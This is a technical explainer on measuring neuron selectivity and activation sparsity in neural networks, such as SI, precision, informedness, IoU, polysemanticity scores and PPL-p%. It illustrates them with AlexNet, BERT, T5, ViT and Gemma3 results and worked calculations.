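Top-60 precision comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They showed crowdworkers the 60 image regions that activated a neuron most, and asked them to name a common theme and mark the images that didn't fit. Precision is the share of the 60 that fit the theme. Around 60% of the neurons in each layer scored above 75%, the cutoff Gale and colleagues use to define an object detector. The workers could name any theme, including "blue" or "vertical lines". Gale and colleagues replaced these themes with the dataset's class labels, a harder test for a neuron that responds to, say, wheels on many kinds of vehicle.

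A neuron has localist selectivity if every image of one class activates it more than any image of any other class. Recall at perfect precision turns this all-or-nothing test into a graded measure, the share of a class's images that activate the neuron more than every image from the other classes. A single odd or mislabelled image can ruin this score, so Gale and colleagues also computed recall at 95% precision.

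Informedness measures how well a neuron works as a yes/no classifier for a class at a given activation threshold. It is recall (the share of the class's images that activate the neuron above the threshold) minus the false-positive rate (the share of all other images that do). Maximum informedness is the highest value over all classes and thresholds. It is 0 for a neuron that can't distinguish any class from the rest and 1 for a neuron that separates one class perfectly.

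Mutual information is the number of bits that the activation gives about the label, taking all classes into account. With ten equally common classes, an on/off neuron that responds to exactly one class gives 0.47 bits, because it is usually silent, and silence rules out only that class. A neuron that responds to exactly five classes gives 1 bit, because it always rules out half of the classes. SI ranks the two neurons in the opposite order, with 1 for the one-class neuron and 0.38 for the five-class neuron.

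The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's values during training, lowered SI and raised mutual information. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) proposes a compromise measure that keeps only the information for the most distinctive class. It gives 3.3 bits for the one-class neuron and 1 bit for the five-class neuron, so it ranks them in the same order as SI.

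*Network Dissection* (2017) measures selectivity by where in the picture a feature map is active. It sets each neuron's threshold so that the activation exceeds it at 0.5% of all image locations, and compares those locations with the regions that show a given concept, such as "bus" or "red". The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of locations in both regions divided by the number in either. A neuron counts as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04.

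For the butterfly neuron, which is number 1199 in the layer fc6, the answers are:

| Measure | Question | fc6.1199 |
|---|---|---|
| SI | How far does the mean for one class exceed the mean for the rest? | 0.92 |
| Top-60 precision | How many of the strongest responses are to one class? | 0.98 |
| Localist selectivity | Does every image of the class beat all other images? | No |
| Recall at perfect precision | What share of the class beats all other images? | Below 0.05 |
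| Maximum informedness | How well can one threshold separate the class from the rest? | 0.82 |
| Mutual information | How much does the activation reveal about the class? | Not reported |
| Network Dissection's IoU | Does the active region match the concept's region? | Not applicable |

Recall at perfect precision is at most 59 out of 1,241, because one of the top 60 images is not a Monarch and only the Monarchs ranked above it count. IoU doesn't apply because fc6 is a fully connected layer, so its neurons have no spatial map.

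### Thousands of neurons in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They randomly chose 233 neurons from its last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 from fc6 and 2,239 from the next layer, fc7. Leaving out the misclassified images probably makes the neurons look more selective than they are.

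In fc7, 1,487 neurons, about two thirds of those tested, had an SI above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No neuron in any of the three layers was localist. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for another Monarch neuron, fc7.255. That neuron had an SI of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97, but at least one non-Monarch image activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

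A neuron can also have a high SI but very low precision. Neuron fc7.31 had the highest SI in the hidden layers (0.94), but only 11 images of a single class among its top 100. The neuron with the highest SI in fc6 (0.93) had only 1. Across all neurons, SI and precision had a correlation of 0.38, and maximum informedness correlated with each at only about 0.15.

A neuron's SI is often only slightly higher for its top class than for its second. In fc7, the average SI was 0.848 for the top class and 0.831 for the second. Calling one neuron a maypole neuron would be misleading, because it scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, and orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most.

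To find out what the neurons seemed to detect, Gale and colleagues also generated pictures that strongly activated each neuron and asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 4.3% of the conv5 neurons and 3.1% of the fc6 neurons, compared with 59.3% in the output layer, where training assigns one class to each neuron. Among neurons with a clear interpretation, that interpretation matched the class with the highest SI only 18.9% of the time in fc6 and never in conv5. For example, all the volunteers saw objects in the pictures for neuron conv5.183 and described them as dogs, but the neuron's highest-SI class was "monitor".

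These disagreements don't rule out fully localist neurons. Gale and colleagues contrast AlexNet with earlier experiments on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Those networks developed localist neurons for letters and words when trained to remember several words at once, whereas AlexNet only has to recognise one image at a time. The recurrent networks were also much smaller, and Gale and colleagues say that size, rather than the task, might explain the difference.

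### False alarms and rare classes

According to Gale and colleagues, more than 99% of the images above fc6.1199's best threshold are false alarms. Even so, at most 18% of the images from other classes are above that threshold, because the neuron's informedness (recall minus the false-positive rate) is 0.82 and recall can't exceed 1.

The confusion comes from two meanings of "false-alarm rate". The paper's methods section defines it as the share of other-class images that are above the threshold, and that share must be below 18%. The 99% figure is the share of above-threshold images that come from other classes. It depends heavily on how common the class is, and only 1 in 581 images is a Monarch.

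Even with that definition, 99% is slightly too high. Of the 1,241 Monarch images, 72 have an activation of zero, so at most 1,169 can be above any useful threshold, and recall is at most 0.942. The false-positive rate is then at most $0.942 - 0.82 = 0.122$. At that rate, about 87,900 of the 720,295 other images are above the threshold, and they make up 98.7% of all images above it. Gale and colleagues also give a figure of over 99% for the neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91, but a similar calculation gives a maximum of about 98%.

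Even a very good detector would have many false alarms on this dataset. If 99% of the Monarchs and only 1% of the other images were above a neuron's threshold, 85% of the images above the threshold would still be false alarms. With equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, fc6.1199's share of false alarms would drop from 98.7% to about 11% without any change to the neuron.

This neuron is a poor detector of Monarch butterflies by itself, but it provides good evidence that an image shows one. At its best threshold, almost all the images it picks out show something else, and at the stricter top-60 threshold it misses 95% of the Monarchs. However, Monarchs are at least seven times as common above the best threshold as in the whole image set, and the threshold's accuracy on Monarchs and its accuracy on other images average 91%. AlexNet can combine this evidence with that from the 4,095 other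 neurons in the same layer, so no single neuron has to identify Monarchs on its own.

Gale and colleagues say the choice of standard for an "object detector" is a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the neuron gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. fc6.1199 meets this standard if rates are compared, because its hit rate is at least 82% and its false-positive rate is below 18%. It fails if counts are compared, because it gives tens of thousands of false alarms and at most 1,169 hits.

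Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a similar neuron in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. Their network, VGG-16, learned to classify scenes such as airfields and kitchens without object labels, yet one of its neurons could separate airplanes from other ImageNet images with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of other images that the threshold correctly rejects, so this corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. Bau and colleagues call this neuron an airplane detector, while Gale and colleagues deny that their butterfly neuron detects butterflies, even though it scores higher on this measure.

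The most useful figures to report are recall, the false-positive rate and class size, because readers can use them to calculate the share of false alarms for any mix of images.

### More classes, higher SI

SI also depends on the number of classes in the dataset. Take a neuron with activation 1 on $k$ of $K$ equally common classes and 0 on the rest. Its mean for the preferred class is 1. The other $K-1$ classes include $k-1$ that activate it equally, so their mean is $(k-1)/(K-1)$, and

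$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{K-k}{K+k-2}.$$

A neuron that responds equally to 5 of 10 classes has an SI of $5/13 \approx 0.38$. One that responds equally to 10 of 1,000 has an SI of $990/1008 \approx 0.98$, although it responds to twice as many classes. On ImageNet, a neuron can respond equally to 53 classes and still have an SI above 0.9, so the 1,487 neurons in fc7 with an SI above 0.9 could include many that respond to dozens of classes.

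This makes it risky to compare SI across datasets. A network trained on 1,000 classes may have a higher average SI than one trained on 10 even if its neurons are no more specialised. Some other measures have the opposite bias. *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, a 2026 study of networks for tabular data, divides a neuron's score for one concept by the sum of its scores for all the concepts tested, and notes that selectivity then tends to be higher when fewer concepts are tested.

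### High scores by chance

SI is also biased upwards because it uses the class with the highest estimated mean. Each class mean is estimated from a limited number of images, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

The effect is largest for neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is on for a random 1% of images, regardless of class, and a researcher tests it on 1,000 classes with 50 images each. The average class has 0.5 active images, but the class with the most will typically have 4, for a mean activation of 0.08. The mean for the other classes is about 0.01, so the neuron gets an SI of about 0.78 even though its activity is unrelated to class. With 722 images per class, the average in Gale and colleagues' experiment, its SI would be around 0.4.

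Sparsity can thus inflate measured selectivity even if there is no real link between them. A researcher who compared activation sparsity with average SI over many networks might find a correlation partly due to noise. One remedy is to choose the preferred class on half of the images and compute the index on the other half, where the random neuron would average about zero. Another is to shuffle the labels many times and see what scores come up by chance. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* derives the chance distribution of its own scores mathematically, so one can test them for significance.

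### Shifts and negative activations

Multiplying a neuron's activations by a constant doesn't change its SI, but adding a constant does. A neuron with a mean activation of 1 for one class and 0 for the others has an SI of 1. If all its activations rise by 1, its SI falls to 0.33, although it separates the classes exactly as well as before. In a simulated example from Gale and colleagues, a neuron is highly active for all ten classes but 0.1 more active for one of them. All of its strongest responses are to that class, but its SI is 0.06. In another of their examples, a neuron responds to one of the 100 images in a class and to nothing else, and its SI is 1.

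Negative activations are worse because they can push SI outside the range from 0 to 1. If a neuron's mean is 0.02 for its preferred class and −0.01 for the rest, SI is $0.03/0.01 = 3$. If the means are 0.01 and −0.01, the denominator is zero. Morcos and colleagues avoided this by using ReLU, but GELU neurons, SiLU neurons and the coordinates of a hidden state can all have negative means.

There is no neutral way to repair the formula. Setting negative values to zero discards part of the neuron's output, and taking absolute values treats a strong negative response as a positive one. It is safer to use a measure that doesn't depend on where zero is. Precision, recall and informedness use only the order of the activations, so adding a constant doesn't affect them. Dividing the difference between two means by the standard deviation, instead of by the sum of the means, also works.

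### Testing a measure by spoiling the labels

A good measure should give a lower score when the labels get worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies two tests of this to scores of how well a description such as "dog" fits a neuron. The missing-labels test removes half of a concept's labels at random, and the extra-labels test adds the label to random other inputs until twice as many inputs have it.

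The tests are easy to work through for an ideal neuron that has activation 1 on all 1,000 images of a class and 0 on the other 999,000 images:

| Measure | Correct labels | Half removed | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI for the class | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Informedness | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| Top-60 precision | 1 | about 0.5 | 1 |
| IoU over whole images | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

SI hardly changes in either case. When half of the labels are removed, 500 strongly activating images count as "other", but they barely affect an average over almost a million images. With extra labels, the mean for the class drops to 0.5, but the mean for the rest is still 0, so the ratio is still 1. Oikarinen and colleagues tested SI's numerator, the difference between the two means, but not SI itself. The numerator failed the missing-labels test but passed the one with extra labels. Dividing by the sum therefore makes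 the measure worse here, because SI doesn't detect the extra labels either.

They also tested a rescaled version of informedness, which they call "inverse balanced accuracy", and it failed the test with missing labels. Top-60 precision corresponds to what they call "recall", because they treat the neuron's activation as the truth and the concept as the prediction. That measure never detected the extra labels. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures occurred with rare concepts. Correlation was also best at identifying the right description for neurons whose function was already known, such as those in the output layer.

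These results are a good argument against using SI or informedness alone to decide what a neuron detects, but a weaker one against using informedness to measure how much information a neuron carries about a class whose labels are reliable. Informedness stays the same when a class becomes rarer, so it does not detect lost labels, but it allows a fair comparison between common and rare classes.

IoU passes the tests, but Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04 is hard to justify. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls it surprisingly low and notes that it is unexplained. Scores are low partly because the method fixes the size of the active region in advance. If 0.5% of all locations are active and a concept covers 5% of all locations, even a neuron that is active only on that concept can't score above 0.1. Bau and colleagues use the top 1% instead, and their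 airplane neuron has an IoU of 0.09 on scene images. Both the cutoff and the raw score are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the concept.

Gale and colleagues took neurons that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of which were labelled as buses. In a version of GoogLeNet, the neuron with the highest IoU for buses, 0.11, had no bus images among the 100 that activated it most strongly. Another neuron, with an IoU of 0.08, had 58. The best VGG-16 neuron had an SI of 0.82 and 53 bus images in its top 100. The test is slightly biased against the neurons because each ImageNet image has only one label, and a street scene labelled "traffic light" may well contain a bus. It also uses different images from those in Network Dissection.

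### Choosing inputs for a language model

A language model's training text has no list of classes like ImageNet's, so a researcher has to choose both the inputs and the categories.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that what a neuron seems to respond to can depend heavily on the dataset. They looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, its top examples were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. On novels, they were sentences about people taking things out of bags and pockets. Each set of examples looked coherent, so anyone who had used only one dataset would have been confident in a wrong interpretation of the neuron.

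They then had annotators look for patterns in the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% for random sentences, but the average neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. This is partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of English. BERT also represents similar sentences by similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

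Random directions, which mix all the neurons together, showed patterns 82% of the time, as often as single neurons did. But these "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, which lacks the natural axes of a feed-forward layer, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about neurons inside feed-forward layers.

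Top examples can be misleading for feed-forward neurons too. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe one in a small language model that responds to a huge variety of unrelated word combinations. In a very large sample of text, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a list of top examples would have hidden nearly everything else the neuron responds to. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the problem by drawing examples from a diverse mix of texts and studying only neurons that promote one particular next word. It acknowledges that a neuron's top examples could still be misleading if they all came from one kind of text.

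### Choosing the categories

Gurnee and colleagues start from a feature, such as "is in French", instead of from a neuron. They label tokens for the feature and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from at most $k$ neurons. With $k=1$, this finds the neuron that best matches the feature. They did this for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored the probes by precision, recall and F1.

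Precision and recall help to refine the category. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while high precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower. For instance, one neuron found with the label "verb" responded to most verbs but not to passive ones.

The choice of negative examples can change the conclusion. Suppose a researcher wants to find a neuron that detects politicians. If all the negative examples are names of other people, a neuron that detects political content in general will look just as good. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron that detects people in general will look just as good.

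One neuron studied by Gurnee and colleagues had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. The negative examples were random tokens from outside titles, and the neuron activated on almost none of them. But when the researchers counted everything that activated the neuron, titles accounted for less than half. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score. The small sample of other tokens therefore made an ambiguous neuron look almost perfect. This is the opposite of what happened in Gale and colleagues' experiment, where a huge number of other images made a fairly good neuron score very poorly.

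Some neurons seem to have a clear function. In a model with a billion parameters, one neuron is active on the word "return" only when it appears in Go code. Another responds to French text, but also to French names in English text. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons have a single meaning, but say this is extremely difficult to prove. One would have to decide what counts as French and rule out, across billions of tokens, every rare feature that might also activate the neuron.

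### Counting a neuron's meanings

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*, and one that responds to a single thing is *monosemantic*. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. SI can't reliably detect polysemantic neurons, because a neuron that responds to both maypoles and chainsaws gets a high score on a dataset with 1,000 classes.

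Several recent scores need no class labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how similar the images that activate a neuron are, giving more weight to pairs that activate it strongly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) splits a neuron's top examples into groups and checks whether the groups differ in meaning. For language models, *TopK Language Models* (2025) measures how widely the meanings of a neuron's tokens vary, using only tokens with a high average activation.

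All three use vectors that represent the meaning of an image or word, so their scores depend on which meanings those vectors treat as similar. If the vectors for buses and trams are close together, a neuron that responds to both will count as having one meaning. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that uses neither labels nor a separate model of meaning. This removes one arbitrary choice, but any such score still depends on the inputs.

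Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that standard scores also don't separate superposition from a neuron's response to one word with several meanings. If a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers, its score may include both meanings and be attributed to superposition, when the neuron may simply respond to the word.

To separate these explanations, they compared activations for sentence pairs that shared a word but not a meaning, and for pairs that shared a meaning but not a word. They used 407 ambiguous words and nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, sharing a word made the activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. In the largest model, average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

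A neuron's sense selectivity index is the difference between its mean activations for two senses of a word, divided by the standard deviation. Unlike SI, it works with negative activations. In the language model GPT-2, 67% of the neurons that responded reliably to a particular word had an index below 0.5, so they barely distinguished the word's senses. Only 0.1% had an index above 2.

Whether such a neuron has one meaning or two depends on whether we count words or senses. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) treats "monosemantic" as a relative term that depends on the inputs, the evaluation method and how finely meanings are divided. It compares groups of neurons under one fixed procedure without trying to determine how many meanings each neuron really has.

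Ait Hou and Hwa instead correct the standard score by subtracting the part they attribute to shared words. Averaged over GPT-2's layers, about 10% of the neurons that the standard score had flagged as polysemantic no longer qualified. They consider this a conservative estimate, since the correction covers only the 50 clearest word detectors for each word. The correction currently requires text in which people have labeled the sense of each word.

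## Activation sparsity in trained networks and during training

Measuring activation sparsity, unlike class selectivity, doesn't require labels, so researchers can do it on any network at any point in training. Networks with ReLU neurons typically start with about half of them active on a given input and become much sparser as they train, even when the training objective doesn't reward sparsity. This also happens when the training data is pure noise, so an increase in sparsity doesn't show that a network has learned something general.

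### From half the neurons to a few percent

Li and colleagues tracked the share of nonzero activations in T5-Base, which has 24 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each. Before training, the share is around 50%, because the initial weights are random, so a neuron's weighted sum is about as likely to be positive as negative, and ReLU sets negative sums to zero. After training, the average is 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer, and individual layers range from 1.1% to 12.0%. The share falls early in training and then stays fairly stable.

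Dead neurons don't explain the drop. Li and colleagues examined one layer neuron by neuron and found no dead neurons, and 99% of the layer's neurons were active on more than 1% of tokens.

In BERT, the weighted sums before the activation function were centred on zero at first, and training quickly pushed their average below zero. The same shift occurred with GELU, so networks that never produce exact zeros seem to go through a similar process. It didn't occur with tanh, which treats positive and negative sums symmetrically. The tanh network was not sparse and was also less accurate.

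Larger models are sparser in percentage terms. When Li and colleagues varied only the depth of T5, many middle layers of the 32-layer version had less than 1% of their neurons active, but no layer of the shallower versions was that sparse. When they varied only the width, wider layers had a lower percentage of active neurons but a higher number of them, so wider networks are sparser by the relative measure but not by the absolute one.

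T5's sparsity was almost the same on training text and new text in every layer. A difference might have indicated memorisation, but this is a weak test because T5 trains on so much text that it has little opportunity to memorise most of it. Fine-tuning T5 to answer questions didn't change its sparsity much either.

Other architectures are less sparse. In ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, more than 10% of activations were nonzero in every layer. In MLP-Mixer, an image model, more than 50% of activations were nonzero in the layers that combine information from different parts of the image, perhaps because these layers have only 384 neurons.

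Li and colleagues multiplied the output of each feed-forward layer in ViT, an image model, by a learned factor that started at zero. The layers near the end of the network became sparser than in the ordinary ViT. Training accuracy rose from 46.15% to 46.85%, but accuracy on new images fell from 47.58% to 46.75%. In this comparison, greater sparsity went with slightly worse generalisation, though the differences are small and come from a single pair of runs.

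### Training on noise

Li and colleagues considered three possible causes of sparsity: meaningful labels, the structure of natural images, and a network large enough to fit all its training data. They tested each cause by training ViT on data that ruled it out.

To test the effect of the labels, they replaced 50%, 70% or 100% of the labels in a dataset of 14 million images with random ones. A network trained only on random labels can memorise its examples but cannot do better than chance on new images. Even so, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Up to 70% random labels, the network became sparser as the labels got worse, so ranking these networks by sparsity would have favoured those trained with more wrong labels. With 100% random labels, the early layers were sparser than with the correct labels, and the later layers were denser.

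To test whether the sparsity came from the images, they replaced every image with random pixels. The first four layers became sparser and the last few denser, but every layer again had fewer than 10% of its neurons active.

The last experiment combined random pixels with random labels and never showed the network the same example twice, so the network had nothing to generalise from and no use for memorising examples. The first four layers were still sparser than in the ordinary ViT. Four of the middle layers were considerably denser, with roughly 10% to 20% of their neurons active, but this was far below the 50% at the start of training.

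A low share of active neurons is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything general. The share could still be informative for comparing networks trained on the same data, since the type of data affected the level of sparsity and how it varied between layers.

Li and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the training process itself, and they prove a result about its first step. Suppose the last hidden layer has activations $h_j$ and random outgoing weights $v_j$, so the network's output is $\sum_j h_j v_j$. The weights average zero, are uncorrelated between neurons, and don't depend on the correct answer $y$. For the squared error, the expected gradient with respect to an active neuron is

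$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial h_i}\,\frac12\Big\lVert \sum_j h_j v_j - y\Big\rVert^2\right] = h_i\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2 > 0.$$

At this stage, an active neuron only adds noise to the output, so reducing its activation reduces the error on average, whatever the data. Li and colleagues prove that the gradient is also positive for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The proof no longer applies after the first step, because the outgoing weights then depend on the labels. The proof explains why activations start to shrink, but not why the share of active neurons settles at 3% in one network and 20% in another.

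### Recent language models with exact zeros

Most current language models use SiLU or GELU, but some developers have returned to ReLU or its square, partly because zero activations save memory and computation. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity in two models with squared ReLU. In a GPT-style model with 162 million parameters, they counted zeros every 300 training steps on the same 4.2 million tokens of validation text. The share of zeros rose quickly from about 50% to 82%. In Nemotron-H-8B, a fully trained model with 8 billion parameters, it was 92.7%.

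Zhu and colleagues counted zeros after squaring, and they warn that this can add zeros because the square of a very small number may round to zero. The effect should be negligible, since in the number format they used, only activations below roughly $10^{-19}$ would have squares that round to zero.

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a gated model with 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the usual SiLU in the gate with ReLU. Without a penalty on activations, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active. They describe this as "more than 20% sparsity", but about 84% of the neurons were inactive.

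The number of active neurons varies widely around these averages from token to token. Cetin and colleagues measured it on about a million tokens, using a version of the model that they had trained with a mild penalty on activations. On average, fewer than 30 neurons per layer were active, but a layer's maximum was often more than ten times its mean. The tokens with the fewest active neurons were often pieces of web addresses, such as "nih" and "gov", or beginnings of contractions, such as "couldn", after which the next token is easy to predict. Words like "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most neurons. The first few tokens of a text also activated many more neurons than later ones. The same model would therefore look denser on short prompts than on long documents, and sparser on text full of links.

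Nemotron-H looks much steadier. Across 256 sequences, the share of zeros never fell below 91.8%. But each share is an average over 4,096 tokens and all the feed-forward layers, so we can infer little from it about individual tokens.

Sparsity varies across layers in a pattern that also differs between models, so a figure from a single layer does not reliably indicate the sparsity of the whole model. In T5 and ViT, the first few and last few layers are denser than the middle ones. In the penalised model of Cetin and colleagues, the first two layers are the sparsest, and activity peaks in the first half of the network. Of the seven Nemotron-H layers that Zhu and colleagues list, the first is also the sparsest, with 97.2% zeros, and one near the middle is the densest, with 86.5%.

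A flat sparsity curve may only reflect the design of the network. *Spark Transformer* (2025) describes a model that keeps only the largest activations in each feed-forward layer, with a target of 8%. The share of nonzero activations is close to 8% both at the start of training and after 480,000 steps. The designers set this share, so it can't indicate how much the model has learned.

### Measuring sparsity without exact zeros

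Counting zeros doesn't work for SiLU and GELU, because almost any model that uses them would have a sparsity of about 0% at every stage of training.

The simplest replacement is to count a neuron as silent if its activation is below a small positive cutoff, but this counts every negative activation as silent. SiLU can go as low as −0.28, so with a cutoff of 0.01, a neuron at −0.28 would count as silent and one at 0.02 as active. Comparing the absolute value with the cutoff fixes this, but no single cutoff suits every layer, because activations can be much larger in one layer than in the next.

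Measured sparsity also depends on how high the cutoff is set. *Activation Sparsity Opportunities for Compressing General Large Language Models* (2024) measures the perplexity of three language models as a threshold sets more and more activations to zero. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so lower is better. It hardly changed up to 30% sparsity. At 50% it had risen, most steeply for Llama-3-8B and least for Mistral-7B. The paper describes this as acceptable because perplexity was still below 11, but a stricter criterion could equally put the models' sparsity at 30%.

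Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, make the tolerance part of the definition. Their measure, CETT-PPL-p% (PPL-p% in the first version of the paper), works as follows:

1. Compute the vector $n_i$ that each neuron adds to the layer's output. In a gated layer, this is the gate times the other weighted sum times the neuron's outgoing weights.
2. Leave out the set $D$ of neurons for which the L2 norm of $n_i$ is below a cutoff, and compute the relative error
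$$\mathrm{CETT} = \frac{\big\lVert\sum_{i\in D} n_i\big\rVert_2}{\big\lVert\sum_{i} n_i\big\rVert_2}.$$
3. Adjust the cutoff in each layer until all layers have the same relative error.
4. Adjust that shared error until perplexity on validation text is p% higher than with all neurons included.

Sparsity is then the share of neurons left out. Luo and colleagues recommend a tolerance of 1%. At the same sparsity, leaving out neurons this way raised perplexity less than using one cutoff for all layers or keeping a fixed number of neurons in each layer.

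The measure also avoids the rescaling problem that affects cutoffs on activations. Rescaling a neuron without changing the network's output doesn't change $n_i$, so a cutoff on $n_i$ excludes the same neurons as before.

PPL-p% is also useful for ReLU models, where many nonzero activations contribute very little. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, the share of active neurons was 61% lower when measured with PPL-1% than when every neuron with a nonzero activation was counted as active.

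Raising the tolerance reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Luo and colleagues averaged results over ten models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. A tolerance of 1% lowered accuracy by 0.16 points on commonsense reasoning and 0.30 points on reading comprehension. A tolerance of 10% lowered it by only 0.45 points on commonsense reasoning but by 3.64 points on reading comprehension, so neurons that seem unnecessary for one task may be needed for another.

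### Opposite trends for ReLU and SiLU

Luo and colleagues used this measure to follow ReLU and SiLU models through training. They fitted the share of active neurons, $A$, as a function of the amount of training text, $D$, in billions of tokens:

$$A_{\mathrm{ReLU}}(D) = e^{\,b-cD^{\alpha}} + A_0, \qquad A_{\mathrm{SiLU}}(D) = A_0 - \frac{c}{D^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $A_0$ is the limit with unlimited data, and the other constants differ from model to model. The ReLU curve falls towards its limit, and the SiLU curve rises. For the models with 1.2 billion parameters, the fitted curves give these values:

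| Training text | ReLU, share active | SiLU, share active |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 9.8% | 32.4% |
| 100 billion tokens | 9.2% | 37.6% |
| Unlimited (fitted limit) | 7.8% | 38.2% |

Both models get better at predicting text over this period, but one becomes sparser and the other denser. They end up about equally good, although the SiLU model uses almost five times as large a share of its neurons. The ReLU model scores 60.0% on commonsense reasoning and 53.2% on reading comprehension, compared with 59.6% and 54.8% for the SiLU model. When activation functions differ, neither the level of sparsity nor whether it rises or falls during training is a reliable sign of quality.

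Luo and colleagues left out the warm-up phase at the start of training, so these curves don't include the whole initial fall from about 50%. They also set the relative error using the last five checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and applied it to all the earlier ones. An early point therefore shows how many neurons are needed to keep the layers' outputs at a fixed accuracy, and the increase in perplexity at that point may be more or less than 1%.

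Sparsity continues to change after the training loss has almost levelled off. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons are still specialising, and suggest using sparsity to monitor training. This interpretation is plausible for ReLU models, but in SiLU models the share of active neurons rises, and one would have to explain why specialisation requires more active neurons.

### Top-p and critical sparsity

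Szatkowski and colleagues use a simpler rule, top-p, which needs no calibration for each layer. It keeps the smallest set of entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction $p$ of the total and sets the rest to zero. For the activations (8, 1, 1, 0), $p = 0.8$ keeps only the 8 and gives 75% sparsity, while $p = 0.9$ also keeps one of the 1s and gives 50%. For (4, 4, 0, 0), any $p$ above 0.5 gives 50%.

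Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity that preserves 99% of the model's original accuracy. To find it, they apply the same $p$ in every layer and measure the resulting sparsity and the accuracy on nine tasks for a range of values of $p$.

This is the highest sparsity that one particular rule can reach. Szatkowski and colleagues call their results a lower bound because a more refined rule could remove more. Top-p is also sensitive to rescaling when applied to a neuron's activation, because it ignores the outgoing weights. In some models, a few enormous activations account for most of the total, so top-p keeps those and discards nearly everything else. In extreme cases, rounding removes the smallest entries even at $p = 1$.

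### The answer depends on the vector

A gated layer offers at least four vectors to sparsify: its input, the gate, the ungated sum (the up-projection), and the product of the gate and the up-projection (the intermediate vector). Szatkowski and colleagues found very different critical sparsities for these in the Gemma3 models:

| Model | Input | Gate | Up-projection | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
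| Gemma3-1B | 28.5% | 22.8% | 33.0% | 50.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 34.6% | 28.5% | 39.7% | 58.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 43.0% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 50.8% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 74.1% |

Gemma3-27B could thus be 42% or 74% sparse. The intermediate vector always tolerates the most sparsity, which makes sense because each entry is the product of two factors and is small if either factor is small.

The low values for the gate are more surprising. In the two smallest models, it is the hardest of the other three to sparsify, although one would expect it to be the easiest because GELU and SiLU shrink negative sums towards zero. The input tolerates more sparsity, even though it doesn't come out of an activation function. Its entries are coordinates of a hidden state rather than neurons, so the result depends on the choice of axes.

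Szatkowski and colleagues also computed effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a whole table of activations uses. Jin and colleagues use the same term for a measure of how evenly energy is spread over the entries of one vector. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the gate and the intermediate vector had similar effective ranks despite their different critical sparsities. This is possible because rotating the activations leaves this effective rank unchanged but can completely change their sparsity, so neither number determines the other.

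### The answer depends on the task and the training

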